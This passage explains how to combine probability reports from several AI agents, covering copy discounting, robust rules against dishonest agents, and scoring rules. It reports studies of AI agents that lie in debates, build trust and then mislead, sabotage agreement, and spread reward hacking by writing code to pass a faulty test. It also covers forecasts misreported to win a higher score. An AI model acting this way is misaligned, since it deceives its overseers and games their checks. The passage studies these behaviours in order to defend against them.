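In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested how copies affect these methods. Her 13 agents ran on only five base models. Some answered directly, some took the majority answer from several attempts, some played a persona such as a skeptic, and some could look up documents. The main test used 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

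| Base model | Number of agents | Accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 76–83% |
| Mistral, Phi 3.5 and Gemma 2 | 1 each | 61–63% |

Dawid-Skene gave the most weight to the largest group, the six Llama agents, which was also the weakest. Its answers matched the group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. Dawid-Skene's accuracy was 0.500, compared with 0.624 for a majority vote. It also largely reversed the ranking of the agents, with a correlation of −0.62 between the estimated and true rankings. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same program had an accuracy of 0.992, compared with 0.978 for a majority vote, so the dependence between agents caused the poor results.

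Berti-Equille's remedy changes step 3 by multiplying an agent's contribution to the log-odds by 1/k if the agent belongs to a group of k near-copies, so the group counts as about one vote. In effect, this uses the geometric pool within a group, where agents repeat the same information, and the multiplicative pool across groups. She grouped agents either by base model or by how often they gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. On the 160 questions, grouping by answers, with a threshold chosen in advance, exactly matched the grouping by base model.

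Accuracy rose to 0.716 with either way of forming groups. On 10,000 MMLU questions, grouping by base model scored 0.707, against 0.674 for a majority vote. A single discounted vote without estimates of reliability scored 0.717 on the smaller set, so nearly all of the gain came from the discount. Repeating the steps still helped rank the agents. With groups based on agreement, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.94 on the 160 questions and 0.68 on the 10,000.

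Discounting each agent also worked better than giving each group a single vote, which scored 0.672 with the same groups. If a group of six splits four to two, the discount still counts both sides, each as a fraction of a vote, while a single group vote discards the minority.

Grouping agents by shared mistakes instead of agreement is meant to avoid discounting independent agents that agree simply because they are right, but it can miss a large group of copies. Without known answers, a mistake can only mean a departure from the current guess, so copies numerous enough to determine the guess seem to make no mistakes and are not discounted. Berti-Equille tested this by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to a set of school science questions. Once they were the majority, grouping by shared mistakes scored about 0.46, compared with about 0.72 for grouping by agreement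 and about 0.86 for grouping by base model if the artificial agents shared one. Dishonest agents could coordinate to create the same situation deliberately (see "Limiting the influence of dishonest agents").

### When the largest group is also the best

The improvement on MMLU depended on which agents were in the pool. On three other sets of questions, the discount made no statistically significant difference. The last column below shows how the agent that did best on half of the questions scored on the other half.

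| Questions | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Discount by base model | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.624 | 0.500 | 0.716 | 0.823 |
| ARC (harder school science) | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.905 |
| SciQ (easier school science) | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.650 | 0.551 | 0.586 | 0.801 |

Berti-Equille then formed 713 smaller pools from the same agents. When the largest group was not the most accurate, discounting beat a majority vote on MMLU in 98% of random pools, typically by 10 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84% of random pools, typically by 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full pool raised the majority vote's accuracy from 0.612 to 0.808. The discounted vote's accuracy stayed at 0.71 to 0.72 because the method discounted the ten accurate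 copies as repetition.

The pattern did not hold on TruthfulQA, where discounting lost in most pools of either kind. In the full pool, it may have lost because it gave the four strong Qwen agents only one vote between them, while three single agents that were no better than the Llama group each kept a full vote.

The manufacturer would therefore need to know whether her largest group is better or worse than the rest. Berti-Equille tried two signs that don't require known answers: how often the largest group agreed with the other agents, and how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Across all 2,852 pools, neither was much better than chance. Given one pool that discounting helped and one that it hurt, choosing by the first sign would identify the one it helped 53% of the time, and choosing by the second, 51%.

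A few known answers helped far more. With 20 of them, picking the agent that got the most right scored 0.805 on MMLU, compared with 0.711 for the discounted vote. On MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, this beat every method of combining agents that Berti-Equille tested. On SciQ, all the methods scored about the same. Known answers helped much less when used to tune the threshold for forming groups, and it took about 40 of them to beat a threshold chosen without any.

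Twenty questions were enough because the agents differed so much in accuracy. With that many questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 9 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the Qwen agents from the Llama ones. Twenty questions would rarely be enough to identify the best of Kohli's nine models, whose accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%. Berti-Equille's agents also mostly worked from the same question, so choosing one agent discarded little evidence. But in the medicine example, keeping only the agent with the lab test would mean ignoring the temperature log and the supplier's record.

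### Modeling which agents agree

A decision maker can also estimate the dependence between each pair of agents instead of sorting them into groups. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair to the weighted vote:

log-odds = b + (sum of aⱼvⱼ over all agents) + (sum of cⱼₖvⱼvₖ over all pairs)

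Here vⱼ is 1 if agent j answers yes and 0 if it answers no, and b is a constant. A negative cⱼₖ means that yes answers from both j and k count for less than the sum of their separate votes. If the agents depend on each other in the same way whichever answer is true, the pair terms cancel and an ordinary weighted vote with a corrected constant is best.

In one constructed example with three agents, the ordinary method has the correct error rate for each agent and still fails. It treats the three votes as independent and gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. The correct probability is 0.04, because the observed combination of votes is 25 times as common when the answer is no. A second construction proves that adding agents doesn't always help. Each agent is right more often than not, but when the true answer is yes, nearly all of them sometimes answer no together. A vote that assumes independence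 gets those cases wrong however many agents there are, while a rule that uses the strength of the consensus makes almost no errors.

In tests with six language models, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated all the terms without using known answers. Their method scored 0.90 on judging whether a passage answers a question, while a weighted vote that assumes independence scored 0.82. The scores were 0.79 and 0.72 on detecting toxic comments, and 0.68 and 0.61 on checking summaries.

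These gains required 1,000 to 3,000 questions. The method also needs several agents, because with too few the votes can't determine all the numbers it estimates. Six agents can produce 64 vote patterns, which give 63 independent frequencies for estimating 43 numbers. Four agents give only 15 independent frequencies for estimating 21 numbers. Berti-Equille tried a simplified version for multiple-choice questions, which scored 0.620 on MMLU, no better than a majority vote.

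### Using whole answer distributions

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a version of Dawid-Skene to more than one answer from each agent. They sampled eight answers to every question from each of nine small language models. If five of a model's answers are A and three are B, it gives 5/8 of its weight to A and 3/8 to B. An agent with accuracy π has a weight of

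w = ln(πm/(1 − π))

where m is the number of wrong options. With four options, an agent that is right 40% of the time has a positive weight, and one that is right less than 25% of the time counts against the answers it gives.

The method assumes that each model has the same accuracy on every question, that all wrong options are equally likely, and that errors are independent. Rozza and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, agreement between models determines their accuracies if there are at least three options and at least three models that don't perform exactly at chance. The models don't have to be better than chance, because models that are usually wrong spread their answers over several options and so rarely agree.

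They tested it on 1,560 questions about general knowledge, science, arithmetic and everyday situations. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| The most common of eight answers | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| The shares of all eight answers | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

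Weights estimated from agreement did about as well as weights based on 780 known answers. The 0.7-point difference in the last row was not significant once Rozza and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in fitting both sets of weights. Keeping the full distribution accounted for more than half of the improvement over a majority vote, which is another reason to ask agents for probabilities. The best single model scored 75.0%. The combination beat that model by 20 points in arithmetic, where it was weak and another model was strong, but by almost nothing on the two largest sets of questions.

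This success is surprising after Dawid-Skene's failure in Berti-Equille's experiment, because these models didn't make independent errors either. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict. But models with different origins shared errors as much as related ones did, so no single weak group stood out. The weakest models were also close to guessing at random, and random guesses rarely agree. Berti-Equille's Llama agents were usually wrong on MMLU but still agreed with one another, which reverses the ranking. Kohli's panel had no dominant group of copies either, and its members were similarly accurate. Dawid-Skene made little difference there, scoring between 1.3 points below and 0.8 points above a majority vote on four sets of questions.

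The method can produce good weights but poor probabilities. Its average confidence in its answers was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. It counts eight answers from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič found that thirty answers from one model provided little more evidence than one. The manufacturer could use the weights to choose the more likely answer, but she would need some known outcomes to turn the result into a probability she can act on.

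The procedure can also explain the agreement by absurdly concluding that every model is nearly always wrong. This happened in 58 of the 84 possible three-model pools when Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, and those pools ended with an average accuracy of 15.8%. With one answer from each of the nine models, a solution with about 9% accuracy fitted the data better than the useful one, and the procedure avoided it only because of where it started. Unlike the problem with near-copies, this failure is easy to detect without known answers, because the final answers matched the most common answer on only 17% of questions in the failed pools, compared with 67% in the others.

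### Finding doubtful decisions

A decision maker who can run only a few tests could run them where the agents' answers look least reliable. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) give each majority decision a risk score based on how uncertain the agents are and how well each agent's confidence fits with the others' answers. Where possible, the score also includes how much the answers change when the options are reordered or the instructions change. This last measure can reveal an unreliable answer even if all the agents agree.

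In one test, 17 models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the majority was wrong 34.3% of the time. In the half of cases with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% in the half where Dawid-Skene was most certain. On MMLU, where the score used no reordering or rewording, those two error rates were 6.2% and 9.3%, so the other two measures are useful by themselves. None of the three measures can detect a mistake that every agent makes confidently and repeats however the question is worded, so the manufacturer should also test a few batches chosen at random, including some on which all the agents agree.

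## Limiting the influence of dishonest agents

An agent with a good record can still lie about an important batch, so the manufacturer also needs rules that limit the damage any single report can do. How well a rule does this depends on what a dishonest agent knows and can do. The most cautious assumption is that the agent knows the truth, the pooling rule and every other report, and that it coordinates with any other dishonest agents. A rule that limits the damage from such an agent also limits the damage from an honest agent that is badly wrong.

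Experiments with language models usually give the dishonest agent less power. It takes turns like the other agents, doesn't know their instructions, and can't pose as several agents. Trimming and voting depend on that last restriction, because someone who runs five copies of a dishonest agent under different names gets five votes.

### One false report

Suppose the manufacturer adds an agent D, which has no evidence and wants the batch shipped, so it reports 0.01. The last column shows the result if D instead wanted the batch discarded and reported 0.99.

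| Rule | A, B and C only | D reports 0.01 | D reports 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-corrected product | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.999 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Mean trimmed by one at each end | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The product treats D's 0.01 as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/25, which outweighs the combined ratio of 9 from the three honest agents. A report even closer to zero would lower the pooled probability further, and a report of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others reported. A rule that uses evidence fully has to let one agent with strong evidence overrule the rest, and a liar can exploit that. With the average, one agent out of four can move the result by at most 0.25.

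The trimmed mean discards D's 0.01, but it also discards A's 0.60, which reflects the lab test, the strongest evidence the manufacturer has. D also still influences the result. Because D's report is the lowest, C's 0.11 stays in the calculation. If D had reported 0.99, C's report would have been the lowest and would have been discarded instead. D can therefore move the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.27 and 0.51, almost as wide a range as with the average. Trimming works much better when the honest agents roughly agree. If nine honest agents report between 0.60 and 0.70, a tenth agent can move the average by 0.10 but the trimmed mean by only about 0.01.

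The manufacturer can also keep multiplying the likelihood ratios but cap how far one report can move the odds. If she knows that no evidence about a batch is stronger than the lab test, she can cap every likelihood ratio at 6 in either direction. The cap doesn't change the reports from A, B and C, so without D she still gets 0.69. With D, she gets 0.27 instead of 0.08. She would still wrongly ship the batch, but one more honest agent with strong evidence could now reverse the decision.

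### When trimming is the best rule

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that under certain conditions no rule does better than trimming. Their agents answer yes or no. The honest ones share a prior and are equally accurate, but their errors may depend on each other in any way. Of the n agents, k are dishonest, and these know the truth and all the honest answers and coordinate their own. The decision maker sees only x, the number of agents that answered yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean trimmed by k at each end is

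(x − k)/(n − 2k)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

They judge a rule by its absolute loss, the distance between the pooled answer and the outcome. Regret is the rule's extra expected loss compared with that of someone who sees only the honest answers and knows how they depend on each other. As with the guarantees for honest agents, the aim is to minimize the worst-case regret.

The proof constructs a worst case in which the dishonest agents always contradict the truth. Suppose there are ten agents, two of them dishonest. If the claim is true, either all eight honest agents answer yes or only two of them do, and both liars answer no. If it is false, either six honest agents answer yes or none do, and both liars answer yes. The decision maker therefore sees eight or two yes answers whether or not the claim is true. Someone who saw only the honest answers would know the truth, because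 the possible numbers of honest yes answers differ between the two cases.

If the prior is one half and the honest agents are right 80% of the time, seeing eight yes answers makes the claim 73% likely. The answer with the lowest expected absolute loss is then 1, and after two yes answers it is 0. The trimmed mean gives exactly these answers, so no rule does better in this case. Guo and Kong also show that no other case is worse for the trimmed mean, which makes it the best rule overall. Its worst-case regret simplifies to

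regret = e × (1 − d)/(1 − 2d)

where e is an honest agent's error rate and d is the share of agents that are dishonest. The number of agents doesn't appear, so one liar among ten does as much harm as 100 among 1,000. Adding honest agents helps only by reducing the share of liars, because in the worst case the honest agents make their mistakes together.

The trimmed mean is optimal only while the share of liars is below a certain limit. Beyond that limit, the best rule ignores the agents and always gives the same answer. In the example, the limit is 37.5%, at which point the trimmed mean's regret reaches 0.5 and it does no better than always answering "no". If every agent instead had a test as good as A's and the prior were 0.2, the limit would be 23%.

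Absolute loss is not a proper score, since it rewards the decision maker for rounding a probability of 73% up to 100%. Squared loss is better for someone who needs a probability, and it has a different best rule. In the example, that rule gives 0.73 for eight or more yes answers, 0.27 for two or fewer, and rises linearly in between. These limits move closer to 0.5 as the number of liars increases.

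| Share of liars | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss | Highest probability under the squared-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Always answering 0.5 would have a squared-loss regret of 0.25, so if 30% of the agents are liars, most of what the agents can contribute is lost. The squared-loss rule also requires the decision maker to know the prior and how accurate the honest agents are. If she knows only the prior, no rule has a better guarantee than reporting the prior and ignoring the agents.

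Both rules require k, which a decision maker will rarely know. Guo and Kong find that the regret of the trimmed mean grows roughly in proportion to the error in her guess. With two liars among the ten agents, the worst-case regret is 0.27 if she trims two answers from each end, 0.325 if she trims one, 0.32 if three, and 0.36 if she uses the plain average.

Less extreme tests of the rules used 100 image classifiers trained on different random samples of the same set of pictures. When dishonest classifiers that always contradicted the honest majority were added, the squared-loss rule did best and a majority vote came close. The plain average became much worse as the number of dishonest classifiers grew. But when the added classifiers were few and answered at random, the average beat the squared-loss rule, which was too cautious for such a weak opponent.

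### When one agent can be decisive

These results don't carry over to agents that report probabilities. Suppose one honest agent knows the truth and reports 1, the other honest agents know only the prior and report 0.5, and a single dishonest agent reports 0. The decision maker sees one report of 1, one of 0 and many of 0.5. She would see the same reports if the claim were false and the first and last agents' roles were reversed, so her best answer is 0.5, however many agents there are. Guo and Kong show that this gives a regret of 1/4 even if the honest agents' evidence is conditionally independent. Without liars, the lowest regret she can guarantee reaches 1/4 only as the number of agents becomes very large.

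A more general result explains why the manufacturer is vulnerable. The lowest regret that any rule can guarantee depends on how far k agents could change the answer of someone who knew how the evidence arises. One liar can do great damage if a single agent's report can move that answer from near 0 to near 1, but much less if every piece of evidence is weak or held by several agents.

This gives the manufacturer a reason to use redundant agents, which would be wasteful if all her agents were honest. She could show the lab result to three agents and use the median of their reports. If two report 0.60 and the third falsely reports 0.01, the median is still 0.60, and combining it with the reports from B and C gives the correct 0.69. Trimming then removes only repetitions of the same evidence. She would have to do the same for the temperature log and the supplier's record, so protecting herself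 against one liar would take nine agents instead of three.

### A dishonest member in a debate

A pooling rule can limit only the influence of an agent's own report. If the agents talk first, a dishonest one can also change what the others report. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in debates between three agents. The agents first answered separately, then revised their answers four times after reading each other's responses.

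Two of the agents always ran on the same model. The third was another copy of that model, an honest outsider running on a different model, or the same outsider instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table shows the final accuracy of the agents that ran on the first model. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the probability of dishonesty above which adding the outsider would lower expected accuracy.

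| Model and questions | Third copy | Honest outsider | Dishonest outsider | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 42% | 71% | 22% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 75% | 81% | 75% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | 40% | 44% | 33% | 34% |

The dishonest outsider halved the larger Llama model's accuracy but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. This may be because GPT-4.1's initial answers were better. It was right about 76% of the time before the debate, compared with 44% for the Llama model.

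Nilayam and colleagues give higher break-even probabilities of 98%, 88% and 77%, because they measure harm by the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For the larger Llama model, this share was 89% with a third copy, which left little room for it to rise, and 90% with the dishonest outsider. But the agents also changed their answers far more often with the outsider, which this measure does not capture. In the first round, changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% to 40% of all opportunities to revise.

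A second experiment tested whether an honest outsider could protect a group that already had a dishonest member. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly.

| Model and questions | All honest, same model | One dishonest | One dishonest, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 14% | 31% | 6% |
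| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

The outsider replaced one of the honest agents, so the last column includes the outsider's own answers. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the outsider being harder to mislead than the agent it replaced, not from it protecting the remaining honest agent. The outsider may also have helped because it was a stronger model. The experiment had no equally strong model from the same family for comparison.

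The quality of the dishonest agent's argument made no consistent difference. But this test used GPT-4.1 on mathematics, where a dishonest agent had hardly any effect to begin with. The other agents could also check every answer by working through the problem, and there was never more than one liar. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, three liars in a group of ten had a large effect on the others' private answers to factual questions.

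### Stubborn agents and trust labels

A dishonest agent can pull a group to its own opinion by never changing it. In the earlier example of repeated averaging, A, B and C started at 0.60, 0.43 and 0.11 and converged on 0.39. If C stays at 0.11 instead, A and B also converge on 0.11, because B keeps averaging in C's opinion and A keeps averaging in B's.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which agents also stay partly attached to their first opinion. Each honest agent's opinion settles at

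final opinion = (1 − s) × first opinion + s × weighted average of its neighbors' final opinions

where s measures how susceptible the agent is to influence. Suppose a group has five honest agents with s = 0.5, which give all their neighbors equal weight, and one agent that never moves. If the stubborn agent is a coordinator through which all messages pass, its opinion makes up 58% of the group's average final opinion. If every agent hears every other, its share is 31%. If it is an ordinary member that communicates only with an honest coordinator, its share is 23%. As the group grows, the last two shares shrink toward zero, but a stubborn coordinator's share never falls below 50%.

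Experiments with six language models gave the same ranking. Over ten rounds, groups of six agents discussed 200 questions about common sense and choosing software tools, while one agent in each group kept defending a wrong answer. Abedini and colleagues used only questions that the honest agents all got right when nobody was misleading them. The dishonest agent turned honest agents from right to wrong in 65% of cases when it was the coordinator, 33% when all agents heard each other, and 24% when it was an ordinary member under an honest coordinator. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also fit the agents' stated probabilities closely, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). When it predicted the last three rounds from the earlier ones, R² fell to between 0.77 and 0.97.

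The formula suggests three defenses: adding honest agents, making them less susceptible, or giving the dishonest agent less weight. In the experiments, going from four to eight agents generally helped, though it helped least when the coordinator was dishonest. Instructing honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive also helped most models, but stubborn agents are slower to accept valid corrections.

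The researchers used trust scores to reduce the dishonest agent's influence. Before the discussions, the agents answered ten questions with known answers. The system's operator squared each agent's accuracy, attached the result as a label to that agent's messages, and told the other agents to follow those with high scores. The table shows how often the dishonest agent led honest agents to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The last two columns show the results when the dishonest agent answered the ten test questions correctly and began lying only afterwards.

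| Model | No labels | Labels from the test | Labels from the test, after good behavior | Labels updated later, after good behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The labels worked well against an agent that lied from the start, but they were much worse than no defense against an agent that first earned trust, because the operator had told the honest agents to follow that agent. Checking answers on a random 20% of later questions and updating the labels reversed much of this harm, but for three of the five models the dishonest agent still succeeded more often than it had without labels.

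Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real agent might not know which questions are tests. But the manufacturer can avoid the problem by keeping trust scores to herself and using them only to weight the final reports. A liar with a good record then gains no extra influence over the other agents' opinions, and she can cap the weight of any one agent's report.

### Sabotaged agreement

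A dishonest agent may also try to stop the group from reaching any conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The discussion ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3 14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller 8B version in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16 (46.6% and 33.3%). Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered the 14B model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all the agents were honest.

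The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failed discussions ran out of time, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. The saboteurs were instructed to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, so this doesn't show that steering a group is hard. The models were also small, and Berdoz and colleagues tested only one kind of saboteur.

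The manufacturer can avoid this kind of sabotage, because she doesn't need her agents to agree. She can set a deadline, collect whatever probabilities they hold at that point and pool them herself.

### When cheating spreads

Trimming k reports from each end assumes that the number of dishonest agents stays at or below k. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In 17 experiments, agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents cheated if they wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

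Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

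When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A shared incentive can therefore make many agents dishonest at once, even if none has seen another cheat.

Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had labeled it as accepted.

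Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

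These experiments favored copying, because forbidden code was the only way to pass and a teammate's cheat showed that it worked. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and none involved reporting probabilities. Still, they suggest that agents running on the same model can switch from mostly honest to mostly dishonest together. Trimming the highest and lowest reports in a team of ten allows for one liar, but if several others copy that liar, the share of liars can become high enough that Guo and Kong's best rule ignores the agents' reports.

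Undesired behavior also seems to have spread among agents outside controlled experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behavior that seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. It cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

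The manufacturer can reduce this risk by collecting reports separately and not showing agents which earlier reports she accepted. If the agents have to share their work, Vaid recommends marking it as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and letting warnings reach the team before it is marked.

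## Rewarding accurate forecasts when they steer the decision

Caps and trimming limit the damage a dishonest agent can do, but they give it no reason to be honest. A reward for accuracy can give it one, as long as the agent wants the reward and its report affects nothing except that reward.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Reversing the sign of a score turns it into a reward, where higher is better. With the logarithmic reward, an agent that believes q and reports r expects

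q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r). It is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so the expected reward is highest at r = q.

Other proper scores work the same way. Each report fixes two payments, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so the expected reward from that report is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. Honesty is always best if each line touches a common curve at the belief it reports and never rises above the curve elsewhere. Such a curve must be convex, meaning that it bends upward. For the logarithmic reward, the curve is

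q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest agent's expected score is −0.69 when it believes the event has probability 0.50, −0.56 at 0.25, and zero when it is certain. The agent therefore expects a higher score when the event is easier to predict. This is harmless as long as the agent can't affect which event it has to predict or how likely the event is.

### Forecasts that change the event

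Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the published probability p, and the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are honest, because each equals the actual probability of a run after readers see the forecast. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.24 for 0.6. If the AI instead announces that a run is certain, the actual probability rises to 0.946 and the expected score falls to 0.054. The forecast with the best score is therefore inaccurate, and it probably causes a run that a forecast of 0.1 would probably have avoided.

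Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a simpler case, in which the event's probability moves a fraction α of the way from its original value p toward the forecast. Under the Brier score, if α is below one half, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With p = 0.80 and α = 0.2, the agent should report 0.90, and the event then happens 82% of the time. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts make the outcome less predictable, for example because supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. Forecasters then do better by reporting something closer to one half than the truth. Chan proves that no strictly proper score makes the original probability the best report in either model, unless it is 0, 0.5 or 1.

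As long as the score varies with the report, fines for misreporting reduce the error but don't remove it. A flat fee combined with a fine would remove it. However, the auditor would have to judge how far the report was from the truth, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best report differs from the actual probability by at most

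L × (distance of the report from 0.5)

where L is the most that the actual probability can change per unit of change in the report. Chan's example reaches this limit, since 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. Other scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes for a yes-or-no event, but the agent's incentives then become extremely uneven. Accuracy might be worth a fortune near two thirds and almost nothing near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes and the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, the error averaged 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared errors of the five probabilities).

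### Forecasts that choose the action

A report about contamination doesn't change whether the batch is contaminated, so the manufacturer can avoid this problem by later testing every batch, whether or not she ships it. But if she tests only the batches she ships, an agent that loses points for every error does best when she discards everything.

Testing doesn't help when each action has its own outcome. Suppose a batch is contaminated and the manufacturer can try to rescue it by filtering or heating, but not both. Filtering works with probability 0.50 and heating with probability 0.25. She asks an agent for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher reported probability, and pays the logarithmic reward for the forecast about that action. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010). *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) also discusses this example.

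| Report for filtering | Report for heating | Action taken | True chance of success | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Filtering | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Heating | 0.25 | −0.56 |

The agent earns more by understating the chance that filtering would work, but this halves the chance of saving the batch. It is not penalized for the false report, because nobody finds out what filtering would have done. Its forecast for heating is accurate, so its record looks perfect.

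Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single agent if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so she doesn't have to build her preferences into the score. Each proposed remedy drops one of these conditions. She can choose partly at random, pay more for outcomes she prefers, or use more than one agent.

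**Random choice.** Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that an agent has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, the manufacturer could take the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, then divide the agent's reward by the probability of the action she took. The agent's expected reward is then the sum of its ordinary expected rewards for the two forecasts, whichever action it makes look better. If the agent dishonestly lowers its forecast for filtering to 0.20, its expected reward now falls by 0.22.

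In this example, occasionally choosing heating lowers the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.4975. But if one of the options were to ship the contaminated batch, she would sometimes have to ship it. Hudson doubts that people can commit to choosing a sufficiently bad action at random. Making such actions less likely makes the policy safer but requires larger rewards. A model trained this way would also need enormous amounts of data to learn about the rare actions.

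The manufacturer can instead ask for a recommendation and give the agent a share of what she gains from following it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every rule that gives a single expert proper incentives amounts to giving or selling such shares. A fixed share is enough to make the agent recommend the best action. She can also learn how good that action is by selling the agent shares at a rising price.

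Suppose a full share pays 1 if the rescue works, and the price rises steadily from 0 for the first sliver to 1 for the last. An agent that expects success with probability m buys a fraction m of a share for m²/2. It expects to receive m², so its expected profit is m²/2. This profit is 0.125 for filtering and 0.031 for heating, so the agent recommends filtering and buys half a share, which reveals its probability of 0.50.

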